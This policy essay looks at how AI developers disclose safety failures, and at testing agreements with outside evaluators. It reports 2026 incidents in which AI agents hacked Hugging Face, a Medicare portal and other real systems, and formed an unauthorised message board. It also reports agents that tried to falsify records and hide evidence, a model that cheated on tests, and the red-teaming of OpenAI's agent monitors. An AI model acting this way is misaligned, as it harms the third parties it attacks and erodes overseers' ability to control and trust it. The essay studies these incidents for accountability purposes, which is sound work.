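GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid and early reporting. Most of its other proposals would make life harder for developers. It wants mandatory reports of near misses, including those that happen during training, testing and internal use. It also wants rules on what data companies must preserve, more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it, independent investigations of serious cases, and checks that companies fix what went wrong. The safe harbour is a sweetener in a package of duties. (Congress has a proposal that might supply the investigators. A bipartisan bill would create a cyber and AI review board, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.)

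Evidence from other fields gives some support for combining a duty to report with immunity. Denmark introduced both in 2001, and reports from its air traffic controllers rose steeply. Immunity also has the fewest drawbacks for near misses, because nobody has been harmed and so nobody loses a claim to compensation. Without victims, an outsider is unlikely to reveal a near miss if the company doesn't.

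FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument about Gold Eagle, a US effort to share AI-related vulnerabilities. It thinks companies will hesitate to take part if disclosure creates liability, antitrust problems or a risk to their reputation, and it asks for statutory safe harbours like those of the 2015 law. Such protections may not be enough, though, since the federal exchange covered by that law lost more than half of its participants while the protections were in force.

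Critics of immunity can point to the causes of the failures. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent escapes came from faulty test environments, and that security standards several years old would have prevented them. If that's right, broad immunity would excuse companies for skipping well-known precautions and remove one of the few financial reasons to take them next time. The EPA has long opposed blanket immunity for companies that audit themselves, though it reduces fines for those that report their own violations.

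Developers may also face less legal risk than they suggest, which would make immunity less useful to them. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US law on hacking requires proof that somebody intentionally gained access without authorisation, and it is hard to say who did so when an AI agent acted by itself. Other laws might still apply, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads people about its safety. But if developers mainly fear bad press or losing customers, immunity will prompt few reports, and the government will have given up some of its power to punish for almost no benefit.

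A safe harbour could also fill up with reports of trivial faults, a problem Pfaff and Sanchirico found among polluters. This would make developers look candid and regulators look busy. The EPA's conditions would be a reasonable starting point for AI. A company would have to report a fault promptly, before anyone else was likely to find it, and fix it. It would get no leniency for repeat faults or serious harm. A regulator could also follow the EPA in recovering what the company saved by cutting corners, though that would make the worst offenders less likely to come forward.

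A pilot would be worth little without a count of failures that the companies don't control. Auditors could draw a random sample of a developer's test runs, find the failures that its staff already knew about, and check how many the company had reported. If staff knew of 20 and the company had reported 12, the regulator should examine the other eight closely. With only a handful of developers, the statistics will inevitably be poor, but if the eight unreported failures were also the eight worst, the omissions would be hard to explain away.

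## Agreements that let outsiders test models in private

Under a testing agreement, a developer lets an outside body examine an AI model, often before release, and the outside body promises to keep most of what it sees secret. Reporting works only if somebody who knows about a failure decides to disclose it. An outside tester, much like an auditor who picks test runs at random, doesn't have to wait for that, and can find failures that the developer would have kept to itself or didn't know about.

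US government testers examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a user's behalf, in private in 2025. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers had at first dismissed some security flaws as "useless" to an attacker, because they believed other safeguards would stop anyone from exploiting them. The testers combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking AI agents, which corrupts the information an agent uses to decide what to do. The combined attack took over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. No promise of confidentiality could have persuaded the company to report this failure, because its engineers didn't think the attack would work.

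### From the contract to the report

METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could escape human control, has published more about the terms of its agreements than most testers. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it the final version of the model and another with the guardrails removed. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, the text a model writes for itself as it works.

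Which version of a model testers get matters because a tester with only the public product may see a refusal and never learn what the model could do for someone who got around the refusal. Developers frequently give US government testers models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The developer then answers questions. A test can mislead if, for instance, the company has trained the model to hide an ability. METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers with making it more confident in its results. In its November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR summarised what OpenAI had told it. OpenAI's assurances included these:

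- It had not artificially suppressed the abilities that METR was measuring.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning.
- It had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve the model's performance drastically.
- It knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results.

METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true. The last one is close to what Milgrom's sceptical buyer would demand. If nobody had asked, a company concealing a bad result would only have stayed silent. Once it gives such an assurance, it has lied, and an employee or a court case might later expose the lie.

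The tester next shares its findings with the developer. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before publishing. The developer then reviews the draft. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR describes an informal understanding that these reviewers would look for confidential information and not interfere with conclusions about risk. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

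Finally, the tester may publish a report or the developer may describe the findings itself. If neither does, the public may never learn that a test took place.

### What the US government has tested

The American testers belong to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The Trump administration renamed the institute and renegotiated both agreements to fit its AI policy. A spokesperson told Axios that they were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, May 2026). On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

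By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the companies had not released. Outsiders have seen reports on only a handful. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI has also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which it described several weaknesses. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them. CAISI may therefore advise American developers who cooperate about their weaknesses privately, while it publicly criticizes a foreign rival that didn't ask for a test.

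Some results are better kept private, because a detailed report on a model's knowledge of weapons could help people who want to build or use them. CAISI can also do some of its testing in classified settings. But NIST did not list the evaluated models in its May announcement, or explain what CAISI may publish and whether a developer can object. Without a list, outsiders cannot work out how often testing found a serious problem, or how often a company released the model anyway.

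A developer that confides in CAISI should also expect several other agencies to hear about it, because evaluators from across the government can take part in the tests and a task force of national security specialists gives regular feedback. CAISI can't fine anyone, which probably makes this sharing easier for developers to accept, but some of those agencies buy from them.

### Britain's institute

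The UK AI Security Institute says its work on developers' safeguards is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. Neither purpose requires telling the public much. Between May and August 2025, its researchers tested whether GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would give step-by-step help with biological weapons, and OpenAI worked with them to improve the safeguards. Anthropic also let the British and American institutes test its systems repeatedly, and has described vulnerabilities that they found and it then addressed.

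NIST (2025) called the resulting security improvements "concrete" and referred readers to the two companies' blog posts for details. These improvements are real successes, but posts written by developers are likely to cover flaws they have already repaired. A company that couldn't fix a flaw, or decided that fixing it would cost too much, would have little reason to write about it.

Secrecy can keep a model's name out of even a public account of its failures. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's team sent a model thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for making a lethal mixture at home. The newspaper agreed not to name the model, for safety reasons. Withholding the name makes it harder for a poisoner to find the model, but it also spares the developer embarrassment and prevents customers from knowing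 whether they are using it. The team did name OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, which it had coaxed into giving hacking tips in about six hours.

In August 2026 the institute named both companies when it disclosed a security incident from its own tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, the worst was an attempt to slip harmful code into open-source software. The institute knew of no real-world harm.

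This case is evidence that a government tester can publish unwelcome findings about its partners. But it was unusual, because the institute had given the models unrestricted internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. The institute therefore had to account for its own conduct as well as theirs, and staying silent would have looked bad if a target had traced the activity to the institute.

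### METR's access to OpenAI

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes 12 assessments that METR made in partnership with developers between March 2023 and September 2026. It also includes three assessments of Chinese models made with no company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts free access to models and depends on developers for permission to do the work.

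Outside testers have gained deeper access over time. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, which the public couldn't use. Access to internal models helps because some failures occur in models that a company never intends to sell.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, counted in hours of human work. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR considered neither figure reliable.

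OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its own use of the model, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR could hardly have discovered these by itself. This counts somewhat against the theory of disclosure, which predicts that developers will volunteer more about behaviour that testers can examine than about behaviour they can't. OpenAI may have wanted credit for catching the incidents.

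On 26 June 2026, METR published its judgement that the incidents it had learned of were a reassuring sign that OpenAI's monitoring worked. OpenAI later said that one of its models first gained administrator access to an internal software store on that same date. Its agents went on to misuse the store during the Hugging Face breach. METR had cautioned that nobody can check whether models are evading a company's monitoring without deep access to the company's internal systems. METR didn't have such access in June, but OpenAI gave it access a few weeks later.

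### Two investigations in the summer of 2026

From 21 July to 11 August, one employee of METR and another of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They had access to the company's internal code, the monitors' instructions and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They found several previously unknown weaknesses in the system.

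OpenAI's researchers and security staff received a 61-page private report, while the public got METR's account on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. Such delays are normal in computer security, where researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before disclosing it publicly. The review covered the system as it was on or before 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had since increased its scrutiny of agents' reasoning and actions, but Rein and Kaufman did not evaluate changes still in progress during their review.

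The same two organisations also investigated the Hugging Face breach. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

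The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free computing to analyse the records. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that these copies made errors and showed poor judgement, and that some mistakes probably remain.

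| Assessment of OpenAI by METR | Access | What stayed private, or could have |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model, its reasoning and answers to the checklist | Details of the answers, longer extracts of reasoning, context about an interim report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model with and without guardrails, its raw reasoning, updated answers and some internal incidents | Any conclusion that depended on non-public information |
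| Monitoring system, July to August 2026 | Internal code, monitor settings, documents and about a dozen interviews | The 61-page report to OpenAI |
| Hugging Face breach, July to August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and nine researchers | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

The review of the monitoring system is the clearer example of access revealing something missing from company documents. OpenAI had already published a description of that system, but even an honest company can't disclose a weakness it doesn't know about.

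The outsiders' contribution is harder to judge in the Hugging Face case. They counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, and found that some agents had tested ways to falsify the records of their own actions. OpenAI published its own report and acknowledged that the outsiders' work had informed its analysis, but comparing the two reports can't show what OpenAI would have found or disclosed by itself.

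### Did OpenAI's review change the text?

Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions for GPT-5 in an online comment after publication. They covered details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it made no changes to its conclusions, main points or tone because of OpenAI's review.

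The Hugging Face report went through more editing. Wijk and colleagues made corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after feedback from OpenAI. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI, to protect its intellectual property, limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. Readers of a paraphrase can't judge the agents' motives from their exact words and have to trust the investigators.

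The auditors also admitted that their judgement calls during drafting and redaction were affected by the knowledge that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They still stand by their substantive claims. I think most readers would agree that the admission makes them more believable, but it also means that OpenAI could influence the text without deleting anything.

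 The people who could say how much it did are those who saw both versions.

In one part of the exchange, though, letting OpenAI read the draft produced better evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their private drafts, the investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

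### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

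Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week visit due to begin in early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on any request for more access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce takes no payment. It can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

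Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI says the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face breach was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, it could tell OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings, but it could not tell the public.

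Apollo Research has six people and four months for its work with OpenAI. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential.

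Companies can hide bad news partly because outsiders don't know whether there is any. The right to disclose a refusal helps with this problem. If an assessor reports that OpenAI withheld evidence on a particular question, readers at least know which question to be suspicious about. But they won't know whether the evidence concerned a dangerous model or an ordinary trade secret, so a company with something to hide can still benefit from the doubt.

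Critics are more worried about access to people. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer without that approval therefore can't privately admit a mistake to Apollo or contradict a manager. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such programmes, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

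### Who chooses what gets tested

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the same testers again instead of censoring it. OpenAI presents outside testing as a protection against confirming its own beliefs, and companies have reasons to want that protection. But they are likely to want it least when they already suspect that the results will be embarrassing.

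A developer also influences the result by choosing what outsiders can examine. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates, and the agreed scope excluded both its agents' unauthorised message boards in training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. A report can be accurate within its scope and still omit the most serious failures. Publishing the list of excluded questions, as METR did, makes such omissions easier to notice.

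There is no comparison group to show how much difference outside testing makes. Companies that invite testers may be more careful than those that don't, and OpenAI might have found the ChatGPT Agent attack on its own a month later. A researcher could compare what Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disclosed before and after their agreements of May 2026, using OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison, but the incidents of that summer probably changed how all five companies behaved.

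Testing agreements could supply better evidence if developers recorded the flaws they knew about before testing began. Suppose a developer lists 40 flaws in a new model and leaves the list with a third party. A tester who hasn't seen the list then finds 20 flaws, and 10 of them are on it. The developer already knew about half of the flaws the tester found. If those flaws are typical, the developer knew about roughly half of all the flaws, so the model has about 80. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The true number of flaws is probably higher, since both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

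The sealed list would also provide the count of known failures needed to measure candour. A developer could cheat by leaving flaws off the list, but it would then face the embarrassment of appearing to have missed them.

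## What brought AI developers' failures to light in 2026

The incidents that came to light in 2026 are the most direct evidence of why AI developers stay quiet about safety failures. For several incidents, outsiders now know when the failure happened, when the developer noticed, when it warned the people affected and when the public found out. If developers stay quiet mainly because they fear exposure, most of the delay should come after they notice a failure. A promise of confidentiality can do very little if the main problem is that developers don't notice failures, because they can't disclose what they don't yet know about.

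### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The public first learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It described an intrusion by a swarm of AI agents, though Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

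On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged odd activity in Artifactory, the internal software repository its agents used. While tracing it, staff found Hugging Face login credentials in an outside account where the agents had been storing files. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the intruder was probably an OpenAI model, and told the public the next day.

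Counting from 19 July, that is quick. But OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists several earlier warnings:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
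- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Yet according to the technical report, the responders who looked into the June alert had already identified the board. Information that might have changed the decision to resume testing therefore didn't reach the people making that decision.

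This makes it hard to say when OpenAI "knew". The knowledge hadn't spread beyond a few employees. A confidential channel to a regulator would have helped only if one of them had thought the matter worth reporting, and the on-call staff didn't even think it serious enough to stop the test.

OpenAI did use one private channel promptly. On 6 July, the day after it found the compromise, it told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Such private warnings are routine in computer security, and they are probably easier to give when the flaw is in another company's product.

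Details of the escape became public in stages. In its first notice, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named the two kinds of model involved and outlined what had happened. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller explanation, including one from Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had also used other people's accounts on four services. Fortune (2026) contrasted that seven-point update with the 23-page report that Hugging Face published alongside it.

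The warnings of May and June were arguably the most embarrassing facts, and they came out last. Neither the first notice nor the July updates mentioned them. OpenAI may have been reluctant to admit them, or it may have needed five weeks to piece together what different teams had seen. Its disclosure of the May observation counts in its favour. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research had agreed to leave that period's message boards out of their report, so OpenAI could probably have left them out of its own.

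### The Medicare portal

The next big disclosure about OpenAI was slower and came from someone other than the company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get private data from a health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public data.

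OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past training and test runs. It didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

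The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public during a visit to the United Nations in New York on 23 September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI apologised six days later, saying the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of public products (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

OpenAI could have written to that inbox in confidence at any time in the 29 days after 12 August. In its apology, it said it had delayed because it wanted to finish its own investigation first. That may be the whole explanation, but a company that feared the reaction would also have found reasons to keep investigating.

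The wording of the email probably caused some delay too. OpenAI wrote that its model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions, and presented the matter as a security vulnerability. The email disclosed that the model had read internal files and created a new one, but it reads more like a researcher's tip than an admission that OpenAI's agent had broken in. Australian officials handled it as a potential vulnerability for several days.

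In the released messages, government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI may therefore have stayed publicly silent after 10 September partly as a courtesy to the victim. Even so, another developer may conclude that if it privately notifies a government, the prime minister could reveal the failure in a speech.

### One contractor, three developers

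Anthropic found its break-ins because of what OpenAI had published. Anthropic began its July search two days after OpenAI's first notice and looked for models that had reached the internet from tests that should have been offline.

On 30 July, Anthropic published a damaging account of three incidents, though no journalist is known to have been asking about them. In one, Claude took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

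All three incidents happened in tests built by the contractor Irregular, which also ran tests for other developers. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. As in one of Anthropic's cases, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Irregular told Sabin that the same security problems had led to incidents at several developers, including Meta, and that it had notified all "relevant labs" in late July.

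Google then contacted the companies that Gemini had entered and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests, but it published nothing. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), it felt that the incidents didn't require public disclosure. It confirmed them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to disclose the episode because it considered it "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment. In Google's view, Gemini had taken the websites for part of the test and stopped when it identified them as real.

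Google and Anthropic are unusually comparable because they used the same contractor and learned of the same kind of fault within about a week of each other. Anthropic also thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It published within six days of finding them, while Google stayed quiet for about seven weeks.

A difference in confidentiality can't explain this, because neither company seems to have had a protection that the other lacked. The severity of the incidents may matter, but if companies hid their worst news, Anthropic would have had more reason than Google to stay silent. Gemini stopped in all three cases, whereas one of Anthropic's models carried on after it had recognised that its target was real. Google may have thought its incidents too minor to announce, as hospital staff did with much of the harm they left unreported.

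Economists' idea of unravelling, in which each disclosure makes the remaining silence more suspicious, fits somewhat better. OpenAI had to disclose because a victim had already gone public. Anthropic could then publish a disclosure that compared well with OpenAI's, and its post lists four ways its incidents differed. By September, Sabin noted, Google was one of the few developers that hadn't disclosed such a breach. But the process stopped at Google until a reporter got involved, probably because outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had anything to disclose.

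### A police tip and government websites

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which belonged to the police.

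On 9 October, days after telling the police department about the case, Anthropic published it in a longer report on its models' unintended actions, which also covered visa forms. The police released their own statement the same day, and CP24's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) carried it. Anthropic's report withheld the names of the organisations involved, so the police statement helped the public learn who had received the tip.

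The police had held the tip since July, but they would have found it very hard to work out that an AI model had sent it. The model's role might never have become known if Anthropic had kept quiet.

OpenAI disclosed several of its own failures on 25 September. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI's agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had accessed anything private.

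OpenAI wasn't the only one with the information, so its disclosure may have been less voluntary than it looks. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, had found traces of the agents on the open web and told OpenAI. On the same day, Transluce announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. It also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at sites in five states, but couldn't clearly attribute all of that activity to OpenAI.

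Earlier that month OpenAI had also made six incidents public and set itself deadlines for disclosure. A deadline that starts when a company confirms a failure could have shortened the 29 days before the Medicare email. It would not have shortened the weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach, and outsiders usually can't see when a company confirms a failure.

### How long each step took

The table gives the dates for the five cases with a reasonably complete record. The times in brackets are measured from the previous step, unless the cell gives another starting point.

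| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Told those affected | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (8 days after the breach began) | 20 July (1 day) | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (up to 54 days) | 10 September (at least 29 days) | 23 September, by the prime minister (13 days) |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July (about 2 to 3 months) | Undated | 18 September (about 7 weeks after Google learned) |
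| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July (about 3 to 4 months after the earliest) | 27 July (3 days) | 30 July (3 days) |
| Anthropic: police tip | 18 July | Late September (about 10 weeks) | Early October (about a week) | 9 October (days) |

In three of the five cases, most of the time between the incident and its publication passed before the developer noticed the incident. For Anthropic's earliest break-in, that share was more than 90%. If Anthropic had published within an hour of noticing, the public would have learned of the April break-in on 24 July instead of 30 July.

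About half of Google's delay came after the company knew. For the Medicare breach, at least 42 of the 96 days came after OpenAI's security team knew. The number may be higher, because the team had made a record by 12 August at the latest and could have done so earlier. Only in these two cases could a greater willingness to speak have made a real difference to the public.

The Hugging Face row makes OpenAI look better than it should, because it counts only the breach. OpenAI took 24 days from the alert of 27 June to tell the public that its agents were out of control. A better response to that alert might have prevented the breach, leaving much less to disclose.

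### What prompted each disclosure

Hardly any developer went public in 2026 without a push. The prompts fall into these groups, although some cases belong in more than one:

- **Someone affected spoke first.** Hugging Face and the Australian government both announced a breach before OpenAI did.
- **A competitor's disclosure led to a search.** Anthropic went through its records because of OpenAI's notice.
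- **A journalist asked.** Google confirmed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal had approached it.
- **Outside researchers found traces.** Transluce had some of the evidence on government websites before OpenAI published.
- **The company volunteered.** The false police tip is the clearest example, and Anthropic's July incidents come close.

Many of these cases also seem to have come to light because of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it reviewed past runs after the incident. The incident also led Anthropic to search its records, and Irregular received Anthropic's findings on 27 July. Irregular warned other developers within days, very probably because of those findings. One victim's blog post in mid-July seems to have helped uncover break-ins by three companies' models into the systems of at least seven other organisations.

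OpenAI might have discovered its part without the blog post, since its own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July and its staff then found Hugging Face's credentials. But if the two companies had settled the matter between themselves, Anthropic would have had no reason to start searching two days later. A private exchange between developers could have passed on the same warning if OpenAI had used it and described the failure in enough detail, though the warning might not have reached contractors such as Irregular.

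Every other company can learn what to look for from a public account of one company's failure, so the whole industry detects a larger share of its failures. The simplest case for confidentiality leaves out this benefit of publicity.

### Unwilling or unaware?

Among the cases that became public, the delay came more from developers not noticing the failures than from their being unwilling to disclose them. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by monitoring their models more closely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic filter that blocks a model when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online, and then alerts a person. Anthropic also searched other recent tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its own test software, but it did find configuration mistakes that models had exploited. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring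 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

Unwillingness to disclose is harder to dismiss as an explanation in the cases of Google and Medicare. Google told the affected companies but not the public, which is what the theory of confidentiality predicts of a firm that fears publicity more than it fears its victims. Google might well have reported the episode to a regulator in August through a confidential channel. But if Google didn't consider the episode a safety failure, it might not have thought to report it even confidentially.

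Anthropic's disclosures are hard to reconcile with the theory that confidentiality makes developers more candid, since it published damaging failures that its victims had not noticed, and did so without immunity. Anthropic may gain more than its competitors from a reputation for openness. Disclosure may also have done the company unusually little harm in late July, when OpenAI's breach was getting most of the attention. The October report is better evidence against the theory, because by then Anthropic's frankness was much less novel and the company faced complaints from a police department.

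These judgements rest on only five cases, which aren't independent. They come from three American companies in about six months, and two involve the same contractor. None comes from a Chinese developer. That could mean that Chinese models didn't break into anything, that their developers didn't look, or that the developers looked and said nothing. It's impossible to tell which from the public record.

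### What companies tell investors and governments

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about matters important to their business. A study that searched companies' US securities filings for 307 AI incidents found that the filings specifically identified only four (1.3%).

The low figure is unsurprising. Most incidents are too small to affect a large company's share price, and companies don't have to disclose those. Investors can also sue over a misleading filing, which gives lawyers good reason to prefer a general warning that AI may malfunction over a description of a specific failure. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether companies were hiding anything, especially as the researchers must have learned about most of these incidents elsewhere. It does suggest that anyone tracking AI failures through securities filings will miss nearly all of them.

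The second comparison is a disclosure that began in private. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private communications. The public learned of this in early December, when The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

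In this case a private channel to government evidently worked. Both developers reported a dangerous capability without waiting for an accident, and secrecy had an obvious purpose, since publishing the details could have helped attackers. But neither company had to confess to anything, because the fault lay in the cryptography and finding a weakness that human experts had missed is an achievement. The same was true of OpenAI's prompt warning to JFrog. Developers seem quick to report in confidence what their models have discovered about other people's systems, but there is much less evidence that they are as quick to report in confidence what their models have done to those systems.

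### Failures that nobody outside can count

The cryptography case also shows that developers tell governments important things that the public doesn't hear about. Without the newspaper report, the case would be missing from any list of the year's disclosures, and outsiders can't tell how many similar cases are still private.

The table also has the opposite problem, because it can't include a failure that a company noticed in July and is still hiding. The delays between noticing and publishing therefore look shorter than they are. If developers noticed 20 failures over the summer, published five within two months and planned to keep the other 15 secret for good, an outsider in December would see five cases, all with short delays, and might conclude that developers are open about their failures.

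These gaps leave the share of known failures that developers reported to anyone outside almost unknown. If developers knew of 100 failures in 2026 and the public heard about ten, that share could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on what developers told governments, testers and each other in confidence. Better records of the public cases won't narrow that range.

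## What confidentiality costs in legitimacy and accountability

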